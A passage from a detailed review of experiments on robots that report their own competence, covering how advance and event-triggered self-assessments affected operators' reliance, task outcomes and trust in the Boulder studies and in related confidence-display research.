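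Such a swap would still be an improvement. Aborting early instead of losing the robot saves 2 points, and with a real vehicle it could save the vehicle. But aborting a trip that the robot would have completed loses 3 points, and aborting one that the operator could have finished in 20 manual moves loses 1. The average bonus with and without informed reports would show whether the extra aborts gained more points than they lost. The symposium paper gives the outcomes but not the bonuses or the completion times that the researchers recorded.

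Conlon and colleagues suggest that aborts rose because the reports gave operators an idea of how hard the task was. This is plausible because craters are dangerous in both modes and operators could not see most of the map. If so, some operators used a report about automatic driving to judge their chances in manual driving too. On a map full of debris that would be a mistake, because debris did not affect manual driving.

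### How operators divided the driving

To measure reliance, the researchers used the control proportion, adapting an earlier measure of how people and machines share control:

$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{a_{\text{robot}}-a_{\text{operator}}}{a_{\text{robot}}+a_{\text{operator}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{robot}}$ and $a_{\text{operator}}$ are the numbers of moves made by the robot and the operator. If the robot makes 15 moves and the operator makes 5, the control proportion is 0.5. It is +1 when the robot does all the driving and −1 when the operator does.

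Operators with informed reports did more of the driving after a poor report. The control proportion was significantly lower after "bad" or "very bad" than after "good" or "very good" ($p<.0001$). The paper lists no significant difference between "bad" and "very bad", or between "good" and "very good". Operators seem to have treated the scale mainly as two signals, one to leave the robot alone and one to take over. That was reasonable given the bonus, and a simpler interface might have worked just as well.

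The terrain may also explain part of the pattern. A map that gets a poor report probably has more debris and craters, and operators would take over more often when they saw these, regardless of the report. But the terrain cannot explain all of it, because operators also tended to follow random reports, which had no connection with the terrain.

Operators still used automatic driving after poor reports, though much less often. Conlon and colleagues call for research into whether people are biased towards automation in such cases. But some of this use may have been sensible, because a poor report concerned the robot's chance of completing the entire drive by itself, and even a dangerous map can have long stretches of clear ground. Letting the robot drive those stretches saved 0.1 points a move. The researchers recorded where each move took place and whether the operator or the robot made it,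 so they could check whether operators took over near the debris.

### Trust followed the driving more than the reports

After each set of four tasks, participants rated how capable and how reliable the robot seemed, using the two performance scales of Ullman and Malle's Multidimensional Measure of Trust questionnaire. The robot's actual driving had a large effect on both ratings. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 1.13 for capability and 1.0 for reliability.

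Informed reports raised the ratings slightly compared with no report, but neither increase was statistically significant ($p=.06$ for capability and $p=.25$ for reliability). These tests were one-tailed, meaning they tested only for an increase. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the values, to .12 and .51. The paper gives no effect sizes for the reports, but the test statistics and estimated group sizes imply a $d$ of about 0.1 for capability and 0.05 for reliability, if each task is counted as a separate observation, as the researchers did. Whether the robot drove well or badly affected trust at least ten times as much as an informed report did.

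Conlon and colleagues think the choice of questionnaire is partly responsible. They had assumed that participants would count the robot's skill at predicting its own performance as part of its capability and reliability, but participants may have rated only the driving. In that case, they would have had no obvious way to credit the robot for an accurate warning before a bad drive.

Average trust could also change little because the study had good and poor robots in similar numbers. If informed reports improved calibration, higher trust in the good robots could cancel out lower trust in the poor ones. A better test would be whether trust differed more between good and poor robots when operators had informed reports than when they had none, but the symposium paper does not report this comparison. The large effect of driving quality shows that participants could tell a good robot from a poor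 one, but they could do that by watching it drive.

Later descriptions of the study are more positive about trust. The symposium abstract mentions "small increases" in participants' reported trust, whereas the abstract of the IROS paper by Conlon and colleagues lists "increased trust" among the results, without a figure or a test. The change in wording may reflect a new analysis or just a shorter description of the same finding. A later paper on updating reports during a task, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, also credits advance reports with improving performance and trust. Conlon's project page claims instead that participants' trust was calibrated with the robot's capabilities.

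The symposium paper's figures do not establish that informed reports increased trust as the questionnaire measured it. There is somewhat better evidence that the reports improved calibration, if calibration refers to reliance, because operators drove manually more after poor informed reports and less after good ones. But that evidence depends on whether the reports were accurate for the degraded robots. If they were not, some operators who followed a "very good" report were relying on a robot that made the wrong move more than a third of the time.

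The maps did not change during a drive, so an accurate report remained accurate as long as the robot did the driving. Conlon and colleagues expected that in longer and more complex tasks, an advance report can go out of date and lead the operator to push the robot beyond its abilities. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives the example of a search after a disaster, where falling debris or an unexpected obstacle can quickly make the first report obsolete.

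## Experiments with physical ground robots

In the online studies, participants lost points for failed tasks and had nothing else to do while they supervised. Conlon later ran a study in which 21 people used a real ground robot to explore an area while they also worked on other tasks. The robot predicted its competence before the mission and updated the prediction along the way. According to Conlon's project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, the aim was to find out how such a robot can help people balance attending to it with doing their other work.

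Participants in the two online studies used the robot's reports to decide whether it should act. Operators with other work must also decide when they can safely look away, which neither study tested.

The project page gives no results, and no published account of them has been found. It also doesn't specify whether some participants worked without reports, what the other tasks were, or how Conlon measured attention. He was a doctoral student in July 2024, and Israelsen and colleagues thanked him as "Dr." in 2025, so the results may be in his dissertation. Without them, the study is evidence that such an experiment can be run, but not that the reports helped anyone. With 21 participants, it could have detected only fairly large effects.

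### The 2024 paper had no participants

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, published by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir in 2024, reports ten demonstration runs with a physical robot, all supervised by Conlon himself. It recruited no participants and calls for full human-subject studies as future work. Yet Israelsen and colleagues give the impression that it has already confirmed the online results. Their 2025 article lists it among the experiments with human participants, describes it as a study of real hardware with visible physical consequences for success and failure, and credits it with "similar findings".

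The citation may have been meant for the 21-person study. Israelsen and colleagues refer to navigation and search tasks, but the 2024 demonstration involved only a drive from one point to another. Ahmed co-wrote both papers and would probably have known how the larger study turned out. If this guess is right, "similar findings" suggests that the 21 participants did better with reports and trusted the robot slightly more. Without numbers, this is weak evidence, and the 2024 paper should not count as a replication.

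Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir tested whether a robot can detect that its advance report no longer holds. Once a second, the software compares the robot's measured position with the position its earlier simulations predicted. If the measured position is too improbable under those predictions, the software simulates the rest of the task again, with any obstacles the robot has detected since, and sends the operator a new report.

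The researchers use this trigger because simulation is slow. In their computer experiments, comparing positions took about 3 milliseconds, while the new simulations took 46 seconds on average. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) had tested the method on a simulated delivery task. The 2024 paper added a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in a laboratory space of 4 by 10 metres.

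The Jackal drove about 4 metres in each of 60 runs. In 20 runs it crossed sandbags that its simulations included, in 20 it crossed sandbags that they left out, and in 20 a cardboard box appeared in its path. Agreement between prediction and measurement was significantly lower with the unexpected sandbags and the box than with the expected sandbags. The trigger can therefore distinguish difficult ground that the simulations include from difficult ground that they leave out, which matters because only ground they leave out makes the advance report wrong.

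The researchers tested the accuracy of the reports only in simulation, not in these runs. The simulated robot met an unexpected rough patch and then an unexpected wall. When it reassessed itself at every step, it reported high confidence at first, less at about 20 seconds, when it reached the rough patch, and almost none by about 40 seconds, when it found the wall. With the trigger at its least sensitive setting, the robot gave only the advance report. More sensitive settings kept the reports closer to those of the constantly reassessing robot (a correlation of −0.75 between sensitivity and error), but the robot spent more of the task computing (a correlation of 0.86 with sensitivity).

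"Accurate" here means up to date. The researchers compared the triggered reports with more frequent reports from the same software, not with how often the robot reached its goal. If the simulator underestimates how much sandbags hinder the robot, both sets of reports will overstate the robot's competence, and the error will still look small.

### One supervisor and a cardboard box

In the ten demonstration runs, Conlon watched a screen showing the robot's position, a map and its current confidence. He could ask for a new report at any time and choose the time limit it covered. The robot drove itself until someone put a box in its way. It stopped, reassessed its chances and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. Conlon then took over with a game controller, drove around the box and returned control to the robot. After another assessment, the robot reported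 "very good confidence", and he let it finish the drive.

The second report is more interesting because it could help operators decide when it is safe to hand back control. Participants in the online navigation study had to judge this for themselves, and they lost points for staying in manual mode. Seeing the robot's reported competence rise again after they have helped could lead operators to hand back control sooner. It could also lead them to do so too early, so the report needs testing with operators who do not already know how the robot works.

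The demonstration cannot show that the reports improved Conlon's decisions. He had helped design the system and knew about the box, and he made no runs without reports for comparison. The choice was also easy, because the researchers had deliberately left out any ability to steer around obstacles, so the drive could not continue unless he took over. The choice would be harder if a robot slowed down on sandbags but could still arrive in time, because the right decision might be to leave it alone.

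The warning also came late, and someone watching the camera picture would probably have seen the box first. The software reassessed only when the robot's position had fallen far enough behind the prediction, not when the camera first detected the box. The demonstration used a trigger threshold of 0.05, which roughly means that the robot reassesses when a deviation as large as the measured one had a 5 per cent chance of occurring. In the simulations, the researchers set a minimum spread of 1 metre for the predicted position. If they kept that rule for the demonstration, the robot had to be about 2 metres from its predicted position along one axis, in a space only 10 metres long, before it started to compute a new report.

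Late reports can still help operators who are looking away because they are busy with something else, so the missing results of the 21-person study are a greater loss than its small sample would suggest.

The report phrases had also changed since the online navigation study. In the demonstration, "very good" began at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to 0.5 on the earlier scale from −1 to +1, where participants in the navigation study would have seen "good". Any comparison between the two has to allow for the possibility that the same phrase stands for different prospects.

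### Drivers and confidence displays in 2013

In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Desai and others had participants take a real robot with a confidence display through a course and choose how much of the driving to leave to it. The researchers made the robot less reliable at different points in the run and measured trust both during and after the drive. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how participants divided the driving with the robot, independently of their trust in it.

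This result fits the online navigation study, in which informed reports affected who drove but hardly affected trust ratings. It adds useful support because the robot was real and the confidence display could change during the run. But a change in who drives is not necessarily an improvement. The researchers also planned the failures, so the experiment shows much more about how people respond to a confidence signal than about whether a robot can compute a good one in unfamiliar surroundings.

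Desai and others also found that trust changed slowly, and that questionnaires given after a run didn't show the trust people had lost because of early failures. In the online navigation study, participants rated their trust only after each set of four tasks, so a robot's report could have prevented or caused a loss of trust in the first task without changing the rating much.

*Robot Confidence and Trust Alignment*, by Kaniarasu and others (2013), examines how closely a user's trust follows the robot's performance, which is a better standard for judging a confidence display than average trust.

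### A crew in the Utah desert

The Boulder group also took a robot on a two-week mission to the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where crews live and work as if they were on Mars. University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024) describes the mission. Pawel Sawicki, a Boulder graduate, commanded a crew of six. Their 30-pound, four-wheeled robot drove itself to different sites and filmed them to build an all-round view of the area.

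Before each task, the robot checked whether it could reach the site, avoid the obstacles and get back on its remaining battery. If the crew could see each answer separately, they had more information than a single confidence statement gave them. A crew can charge a low battery or shorten the trip, but a blocked route calls for a different site or a person to drive.

The robot had some faults early on but completed every survey the crew requested. This is ambiguous evidence about whether the reports helped. The robot may have been capable of anything the crew was likely to ask, or the crew may have learned from the reports to request only surveys it could complete, which is the purpose of the reports. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often the robot reported poor prospects, what the crew did next, and what a crew without reports would have requested.

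Sawicki said the team would write a paper about the mission. Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues have since published a study from the station, *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (2025). The mission's six crew members are too few to reliably compare people who receive the robot's reports with people who don't, but repeated missions by the same crew could show how their requests change as they get to know the robot.

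The mission exposed the robot to problems that an online study leaves out. The crew worked outdoors in spacesuits. They could reach Conlon, who was in Colorado, only by email and had to wait for a reply. Sawicki said one of the main lessons was to make the system robust enough for such conditions. An operator who cannot ask the developer about a puzzling report will have to guess what it means or do without it.

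### What a second task changes

A simple example shows why other work might make competence reports more valuable. Suppose a robot gets stuck three times an hour and waits until the operator notices. Each look at the robot takes 10 seconds away from the operator's other work, and a minute of the robot's time is worth as much as a minute of the operator's. If the operator looks every $t$ minutes, the looks take up $10/t$ minutes an hour. The robot waits $t/2$ minutes on average each time it gets stuck, or $1.5t$ minutes an hour. The total loss is

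$$\frac{10}{t}+1.5t \text{ minutes an hour.}$$

The loss is smallest, at about 7.7 minutes an hour, when the operator looks about every 2.6 minutes. If the robot instead sends a report whenever it gets stuck, after 46 seconds of computing, and the operator looks only then, the loss falls to 2.8 minutes an hour. The robot waits for 2.3 of those minutes, and the operator spends the other half minute looking. The reports save nearly 5 minutes an hour even though they arrive late.

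About five unnecessary reassessments an hour would cancel this gain. In the 2024 demonstration, the total task time was the driving time plus the assessment time, so the robot evidently did not drive while assessing itself. Each unnecessary reassessment in the example would therefore waste 46 seconds of the robot's time and 10 seconds of the operator's. If assessments took no time, the operator could receive more than 40 unnecessary reports an hour before being worse off than with regular looks.

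*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* recommends setting the trigger's sensitivity according to the mission, higher for a Mars rover than for a food delivery robot in San Francisco. The example suggests that the setting should also depend on the operator's workload. Operators who are already watching the robot gain little from frequent reports. Those doing absorbing work benefit more from each useful report, but a useless one also does them more harm.

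Advance reports can also help operators decide how often to check the robot. If the robot in the example predicted 12 stoppages an hour instead of 3, and sent no further reports, the operator should look every 1.3 minutes instead of every 2.6. This would be a good use of the report even if the operator never refused a task or touched the controls. The control proportion would not reflect this change, because it counts only who makes the moves. A study with a second task therefore needs to record where people look, or at least how well they do the other work, as well as what happens to the robot.

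### What physical consequences change

Real damage raises the success rate that an operator should insist on. In the earlier delegation example, where success earned 10 points and failure lost 30, the line was 75 per cent. If failure instead loses 490 points because it wrecks an expensive vehicle, the line becomes

$$p>\frac{490}{10+490}=0.98.$$

A scale of five phrases doesn't help an operator decide whether to send the robot. On the example map from the navigation study, "very good" covered every chance of success above 92 per cent, so it would describe both a robot worth sending and one that should stay where it is.

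The small number of simulations makes this worse. In the 2024 paper, each report came from only 10 simulated drives, compared with 100 in the navigation study. A robot that fails one drive in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of completing all 10 and so reporting the highest possible confidence. This may be acceptable if a failure only loses time, but if the robot could drive off a cliff, the software needs to run many more simulations, and the operator will wait longer for the report.

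In the laboratory, the Jackal stopped automatically when something blocked its path, so a failure only left it standing in front of a cardboard box. The researchers also removed most of the difficulty of perceiving its surroundings by using motion-capture cameras to supply the robot's position and printed markers to identify the obstacles. These choices made it easier to isolate the trigger, but they removed many of the errors that make a real robot's report differ from a simulated one.

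Physical trials are also slow, so someone working with a real robot may see only a handful of missions, whereas the delivery supervisors judged 30 problems each. If a robot succeeds on 92 per cent of the missions for which it reports very good confidence, about two in three participants would see five such missions without a failure. With a success rate of 75 per cent, nearly one in four still would. Participants in a short physical study therefore have little chance to learn how reliable the reports are, and may accept them as stated.

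## Other experiments in which a simulated robot or aid states its confidence

Other research groups have tested machines that report their confidence, but usually in something narrower than a whole task. The truck in the delivery experiment predicted how an entire trip would go, whereas most of the systems below gave advice, such as that a building was safe to enter, and the operator decided whether to follow it. Some also reported how likely the advice was to be right. Compliance, a form of reliance, is the share of advice that people follow.

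The systems also gave operators different kinds of information. Some reported only a confidence level, such as "67% confident". Others gave reasons for their advice, such as sensor readings or the constraints behind a plan, and others described hazards in the surroundings. A confidence level helps the operator estimate the robot's chance of success. Information about the surroundings can do that too, but it may also help the operator drive better by hand. Reasons are most useful when the robot has overlooked something, since the operator may notice what it missed. Many studies gave people several kinds of information at once, so it is hard to attribute an effect to the confidence level alone.

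### A scouting robot that was sometimes wrong

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*) compared confidence levels directly with reasons. They recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed data from 140. Each participant did three simulated reconnaissance missions, each with eight buildings to search. A robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off each took about 30 seconds, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

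Each participant worked with one of six robots. Three were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so they occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. In each group of three, one robot gave only its verdict, one added a confidence percentage, and one added what its sensors had found. The percentages came from the robot's planning model, which assigns probabilities to hidden facts such as whether gunmen are inside. If the camera missed the gunmen but another sensor detected signs of danger, the conflicting evidence lowered the robot's confidence in its wrong verdict.

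The table gives the average results for the faulty robot.

| What the faulty robot told participants | Participants | Missions that succeeded | Correct decisions | Advice followed | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 31 | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 4.31 |
| Verdict and confidence level | 19 | 97.1% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 6.15 |
| Verdict and sensor findings | 18 | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 6.07 |

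Both additions significantly improved mission success, correct decisions and trust, and Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Compliance did not change significantly. On its own, that would suggest that the reports had little effect on reliance, but the compliance rate mixes good advice with bad. Let $C$ be the share of advice that participants followed, $K$ the share of their decisions that were correct, and $e$ the share of advice that was wrong. A decision is correct if the participant follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so as a share of all decisions,

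$$\text{right advice followed}=\frac{C+K-e}{2}.$$

The robot was wrong in 16.7 per cent of cases. If that rate held in each group, participants who got only the verdict followed about 78 per cent of the right advice and 57 per cent of the wrong advice. Those who also saw confidence levels followed about 96 per cent of the right advice and 28 per cent of the wrong advice. These are rough estimates, partly because participants who died in the simulation had to search the town again and may have remembered what was inside. But the difference is large, and it is the kind a competence report should produce.

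Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. Participants who got only its verdict did worse, because they rejected a lot of good advice and still followed most of the bad. Some of this was probably sensible caution, since putting on unnecessary gear took only a minute, while missing a gunman meant failing the mission. The confidence levels helped people direct their caution to the buildings where the robot was more likely to be wrong.

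With the flawless robot, the additions made no significant difference to any measure. The delegation rule predicts this for decisions, because there was no bad advice to reject. Participants followed 93.4 per cent of this robot's advice when they saw only the verdict and 87.8 per cent when they also saw confidence levels. The drop may be due to chance, but a robot that is always right understates its ability when it reports less than full confidence, which could cause unnecessary doubt.

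Participants who got only verdicts rated their trust in the flawless robot at 6.39 and in the faulty one, which was wrong one time in six, at 4.31. Those who also got confidence levels trusted the two robots about equally, at 6.18 and 6.15. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty robot gained trust because its explanations made it more useful. That seems reasonable, since advice is more useful if it comes with a warning when it is doubtful. It also means that good reports can improve decisions while making trust ratings a worse guide to the robot's ability.

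These results agree with the two Colorado online studies on performance, but the effect on trust was much larger. One likely reason is that participants got quick and frequent feedback. They received a report for every building and found out whether the verdict was right when they entered, so they had at least eight chances per mission to learn what a low percentage meant. In the navigation experiment, operators got one report per drive, and if they took the controls, they never learned whether the robot would have managed alone.

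The size of the effects calls for some caution because recruitment was not completely random across the groups. After a server failure lost some data, the researchers recruited extra people for the verdict-only groups, and they later recovered the lost records. The study also measured understanding only by asking participants to rate their own. With the faulty robot, those who saw confidence levels rated their understanding of its decision-making at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who saw only verdicts, although a percentage does not explain how the robot decides. Anyone repairing the robot would need the sensor findings, which could show that the camera was at fault.

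### Confidence that changes during the task

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a confidence display that updated continually during the task. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its current confidence.

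The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working, which suggests that in-task reports can help an operator recover from a bad decision as well as avoid one. Delivery supervisors could not reverse their decisions in this way because they could not recall a truck.

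The comparison also isolates the value of information about the current case. Both groups knew something about the aid's reliability, so the benefit must have come from the updates. Part of the benefit could still have come from the updates' novelty, since a display that keeps changing may make pilots more attentive whatever it shows. A group that received random updates would have tested this.

Kaniarasu and others found a similar benefit with a robot that people drove along a set path while responding to secondary tasks. According to Israelsen, an on-screen indicator showed high, neutral or low confidence depending on the robot's mode, and participants rated their trust every 20 seconds. The indicator reduced both misuse and disuse. As in the experiment by Desai and others, the researchers had planned the robot's behaviour. Israelsen notes that most robots at the time could not assess their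 own reliability.

### Plans for several unmanned vehicles

A group of studies supported by the US Department of Defense tested fuller explanations. They used a scheme called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, which sorts the information a machine can give its operator into three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's current state and plan, and level 2 covers its reasoning. Level 3 covers its predictions, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty attached to it, so competence reports belong to this level.

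In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and a backup. Every participant did eight missions with only basic information about the plans (level 1), eight with the agent's reasons added (level 2), and eight with its predictions and uncertainty added as well (level 3). Performance and trust rose with each addition, but workload and response time did not. According to the review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), participants were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels.

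This agrees with the Colorado studies, but it is weak evidence that stating confidence helps. The display that included uncertainty also added predictions, so either could have produced the gain. The kind of mistake the agent made also favoured showing its reasons over showing its confidence. It was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, and its confidence level could not reflect information missing from its model. An operator who knows that the commander wants stealth can reject a plan on seeing that the agent chose it for speed, however confident the agent is.

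Stowers and others repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from predictions. They compared screens showing reasons alone, reasons with predictions, and reasons with predictions and uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the most information, though they took longer to respond. This is better evidence that reported uncertainty can help when people already know the reasons for a plan, but the experiment didn't test uncertainty without reasons.

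Showing operators the agent's uncertainty seems to have helped their performance more than their trust. The 2018 review says that trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose at the higher levels in the Stowers study. But *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two experiments on supervisory control, warns that showing uncertainty may reduce trust and make the agent seem less usable. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once uncertainty was added. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a vehicle-management screen, usability appeared to fall when uncertainty was shown, even as performance improved. These papers come from closely related projects and may share data, so they should not count as independent replications. Their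 results are consistent with the navigation experiment, in which informed reports improved outcomes but hardly affected trust ratings.

A related study used a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the mule on a display, and each tried four versions of it. Adding the mule's predictions helped people understand its reasoning and anticipate what it would do. Adding uncertainty to the predictions brought no further benefit, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly. Uncertainty may not have helped because the study asked participants to follow what the mule was doing. It did not test whether uncertainty would help them decide when to rely on the mule, which is where a competence report should be most useful.

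Two experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes for a convoy, show that more explanation does not always help. In the first, participants were less likely to accept bad suggestions and chose better routes when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. This benefit disappeared when the agent also gave the age of the information, for example that the fog report was an hour old. Yet participants reported more trust when the agent gave this fuller message, or no reason at all, than when it gave only the reason, which helped them most. In the second experiment, participants could see information about both routes, and reasons no longer clearly helped. For people prone to complacency, reasons seemed to make performance worse.

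RoboLeader was in a sense conveying uncertainty when it gave the age of a report, because age helps people judge how far to believe it. But participants had to work out what an hour's delay meant for a report of fog. They wouldn't have to do this if the robot could calculate a confidence level and state it.

### Hazards instead of confidence

*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested giving operators information about the robot's surroundings. Sixteen university staff and students used a real Jackal robot to search a mock disaster site for victims. They could drive the robot themselves or let it follow a planned route, while also judging whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images. Each participant did one five-minute trial with hazard indicators and one without.

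The indicators were scores from 0 to 1 for radiation, signs of human activity, and noise in the robot's laser scanner. Signs of human activity, such as scattered belongings, indicated where a victim might be, but not how well the robot could drive. The laser noise score is closer to a competence report, because heavy noise can disable the robot's navigation, but the operator still had to judge how much noise the robot could tolerate.

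The researchers analysed data from 14 participants. With the indicators, people switched driving modes sooner when the situation changed ($p=.040$), reported a lower workload ($p=.007$) and trusted their own picture of the situation more ($p=.031$). Their trust in the robot system also rose, but not significantly ($p=.080$). The indicators did not significantly increase the number of victims people found, how often they completed the route or how well they did on the shapes.

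An alarm without any scores might have sped up the switch to manual driving as much as the indicators did. A warning sound played when a score rose, and the training had recommended switching when the situation changed. The researchers also tested 12 measures without correcting for the number of tests, and none of the three significant results would remain significant under the strictest common correction.

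Participants with little trust in the robot mostly left it in automatic mode when they had no indicators, but mostly drove by hand when they had them. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a better picture of the scene gave these people the confidence to take over. If so, hazard information can reduce reliance on a robot by making manual driving more attractive, without changing what people think of the robot. The experiment had too few participants to establish this, but the possibility matters for interpreting the navigation experiment, where some operators may have been responding to what a poor report implied about the ground ahead.

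### When confidence makes no difference

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment on managing unmanned vehicles, disagrees most clearly with the Colorado results. Receiving the automation's confidence did not make participants faster or more accurate in deciding when to use its advice, nor did it improve their workload, trust or usability ratings. Transparency did make them more accurate in these decisions. Bartlett and McCarley had earlier also found that graded certainty did not help people use a decision aid more accurately. But experiments by Wiczorek and others found that alarms indicating how likely a problem was led to better performance than simple on-off alarms.

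The 2024 paper proposes that the results differ because participants in the studies that found a benefit had a second task, which left them less time to check the advice. Suppose an aid makes ten recommendations, two of them wrong. An operator with time to check all ten will find both errors whether or not the aid states its confidence. An operator who can check only three, chosen at random, will find 0.6 errors on average. If the two wrong recommendations are among the three with the lowest confidence, an operator who checks those three will find both.

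A second task cannot be essential, though, because participants in the two Colorado online studies and in Wang and colleagues' experiment had nothing else to do and still benefited from reports. In all three experiments, people could not easily check for themselves. The delivery supervisors could not know whether the gang would catch the truck, most of the navigation map was dark, and the only way to find out what was in a building was to go in. This suggests a broader version of the 2024 paper's explanation, in which confidence levels help whenever checking is impossible or impractical. It would also explain why transparency worked where confidence failed, since people who have time to check a recommendation can check the reasons given for it.

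Null results may also occur because the stated confidence is unreliable. Ingram and others (2021) found that showing people an image classifier's confidence did not increase their trust in the classifier. Their trust depended mainly on its accuracy. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, attribute this result to the confidence measure, which was the probability that the classifier's neural network assigned to its chosen label. Such probabilities are often high even when the label is wrong.

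Warmsley and colleagues tested this idea with 16 engineers and scientists at their own company, HRL Laboratories, in two rounds of eight. Each participant labelled 50 images with each of two classifiers, both of which were right 80 per cent of the time. One used the ordinary label probability as its confidence, while the other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. For each image, participants saw whether the classifier requested help and had five seconds to decide whether to enter a label themselves. They saw the classifier's label and confidence only afterwards.

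In the first round, the better self-assessment raised trust ratings by about 34 per cent. Participants also made fewer unnecessary interventions (4.1 per session instead of 9.37) and let fewer errors through (2.37 instead of 4.75). The team's accuracy rose from 90 to 95 per cent. Results were similar in the second round, where trust rose by 52 per cent.

Participants were told to maximise team performance with as little effort as possible, and the on-screen score penalised both unnecessary help and missed errors. Someone who never helped would have averaged 80 points out of 100. The published error counts imply that participants averaged about 87 points with the better self-assessment and about 72 with the ordinary one, so with the ordinary one they would have scored higher by ignoring the classifier's requests for help.

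This supports the view that confidence has to be accurate to be useful, and it agrees with the Colorado studies on performance. The effect on trust may have been much larger because participants rated their trust after every image, rather than after each set of four tasks as in the navigation experiment. They had just seen the classifier's label and confidence together, so a confident mistake was hard to miss.

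The experiment does not show whether the rest of the system helps. Warmsley and colleagues, who have a patent pending on the technology, describe a closed loop in which the machine estimates its own competence and the person's trust, then decides when to ask for help. In the first round, the machine asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, initially 50 per cent. The threshold dropped by five points if the person ignored a request and rose by five if the person helped without being asked. In the second round, a neural network decided when to ask, using a prediction of the person's trust. Both classifiers used the loop in both rounds, so comparing them tests only the quality of the self-assessment. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of better requests from that of the confidence scores people saw afterwards.

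Alerting operators when they seem to trust a robot too much may be more effective than only displaying its reliability. In Okamura and Yamada's *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), participants inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, either using its automatic inspection or doing the job by hand. When the weather turned bad, a reliability indicator showed a large drop in the drone's performance. Participants who had only the indicator kept using the automatic inspection about as much as before, although they would have done better by hand. Other groups also received a cue when they seemed to be trusting the drone too much. These groups were better than the indicator-only group at telling potholes from intact road in bad weather, but the difference was significant only for the group with a verbal cue. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between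 the groups.

The drone operators failed to react even though the indicator was accurate and the bad weather was obvious. Operators in the navigation experiment did respond to poor reports, perhaps because each report came when they had to choose a driving mode anyway. The drone operators had to notice that a familiar gauge had changed, then compare its reading with how well they could do the inspection themselves, though a well-timed cue did prompt them to reconsider.

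## What operators do when the report is wrong

Some participants in the navigation experiment got random reports. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* covers 1,237 tasks, of which 904 had informed reports or none, so the other 333 must have had random reports. If each participant did four such tasks, about 83 people got random reports, and each of the five phrases appeared about 67 times.

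### Operators followed random reports

Across informed and random reports combined, operators did significantly more of the driving, measured as a lower control proportion, after "very bad" or "bad" reports than after "fair", "good" or "very good" ones ($p<.0001$). The split was the same for informed reports alone, but these apparently never included "fair", so the "fair" reports must have been random. Operators responded to them much as they did to good reports.

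Conlon and colleagues concluded that participants tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. The pooled comparison does not prove this, because the informed reports alone could have produced the entire difference. The paper does not test the random reports separately, but its analyses of variance allow a rough check. These analyses compare differences between groups with differences inside them. The paper prints the results as "F(4,52.57)" for all reports and "F(3,29.04)" for informed ones. The second number in each is most likely the test statistic. If so, the phrase accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in control proportion across all reports, and about 24 per cent among informed reports.

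If operators had ignored the random reports, adding them would have cut that share to roughly 6 per cent. Operators therefore seem to have followed random reports about as closely as informed ones. Those who got random reports had little chance to find out that they were random, because each operator saw only about four.

The effect of random reports on the outcomes is less clear. The symposium paper plots task outcomes and trust ratings for random reports beside the others but leaves them out of the tests. The abstract of the IROS paper by Conlon and colleagues attributes better performance to the robot communicating its self-assessment, as does the project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*. Neither mentions random reports.

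The missing comparison matters because even a random report might change how people drive, by making them watch the map more closely or reminding them that they are allowed to take over or abort. Comparing random reports with none would measure that effect, and comparing informed reports with random ones would measure the value of the information. The published comparison of informed reports with none combines the two effects.

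### When a wrong report does harm

Suppose the robot reports "good" confidence before a drive on which its chance of success is only 0.3. Under the navigation study's bonus, leaving it alone earns

$$5\times0.3=1.5\text{ points}$$

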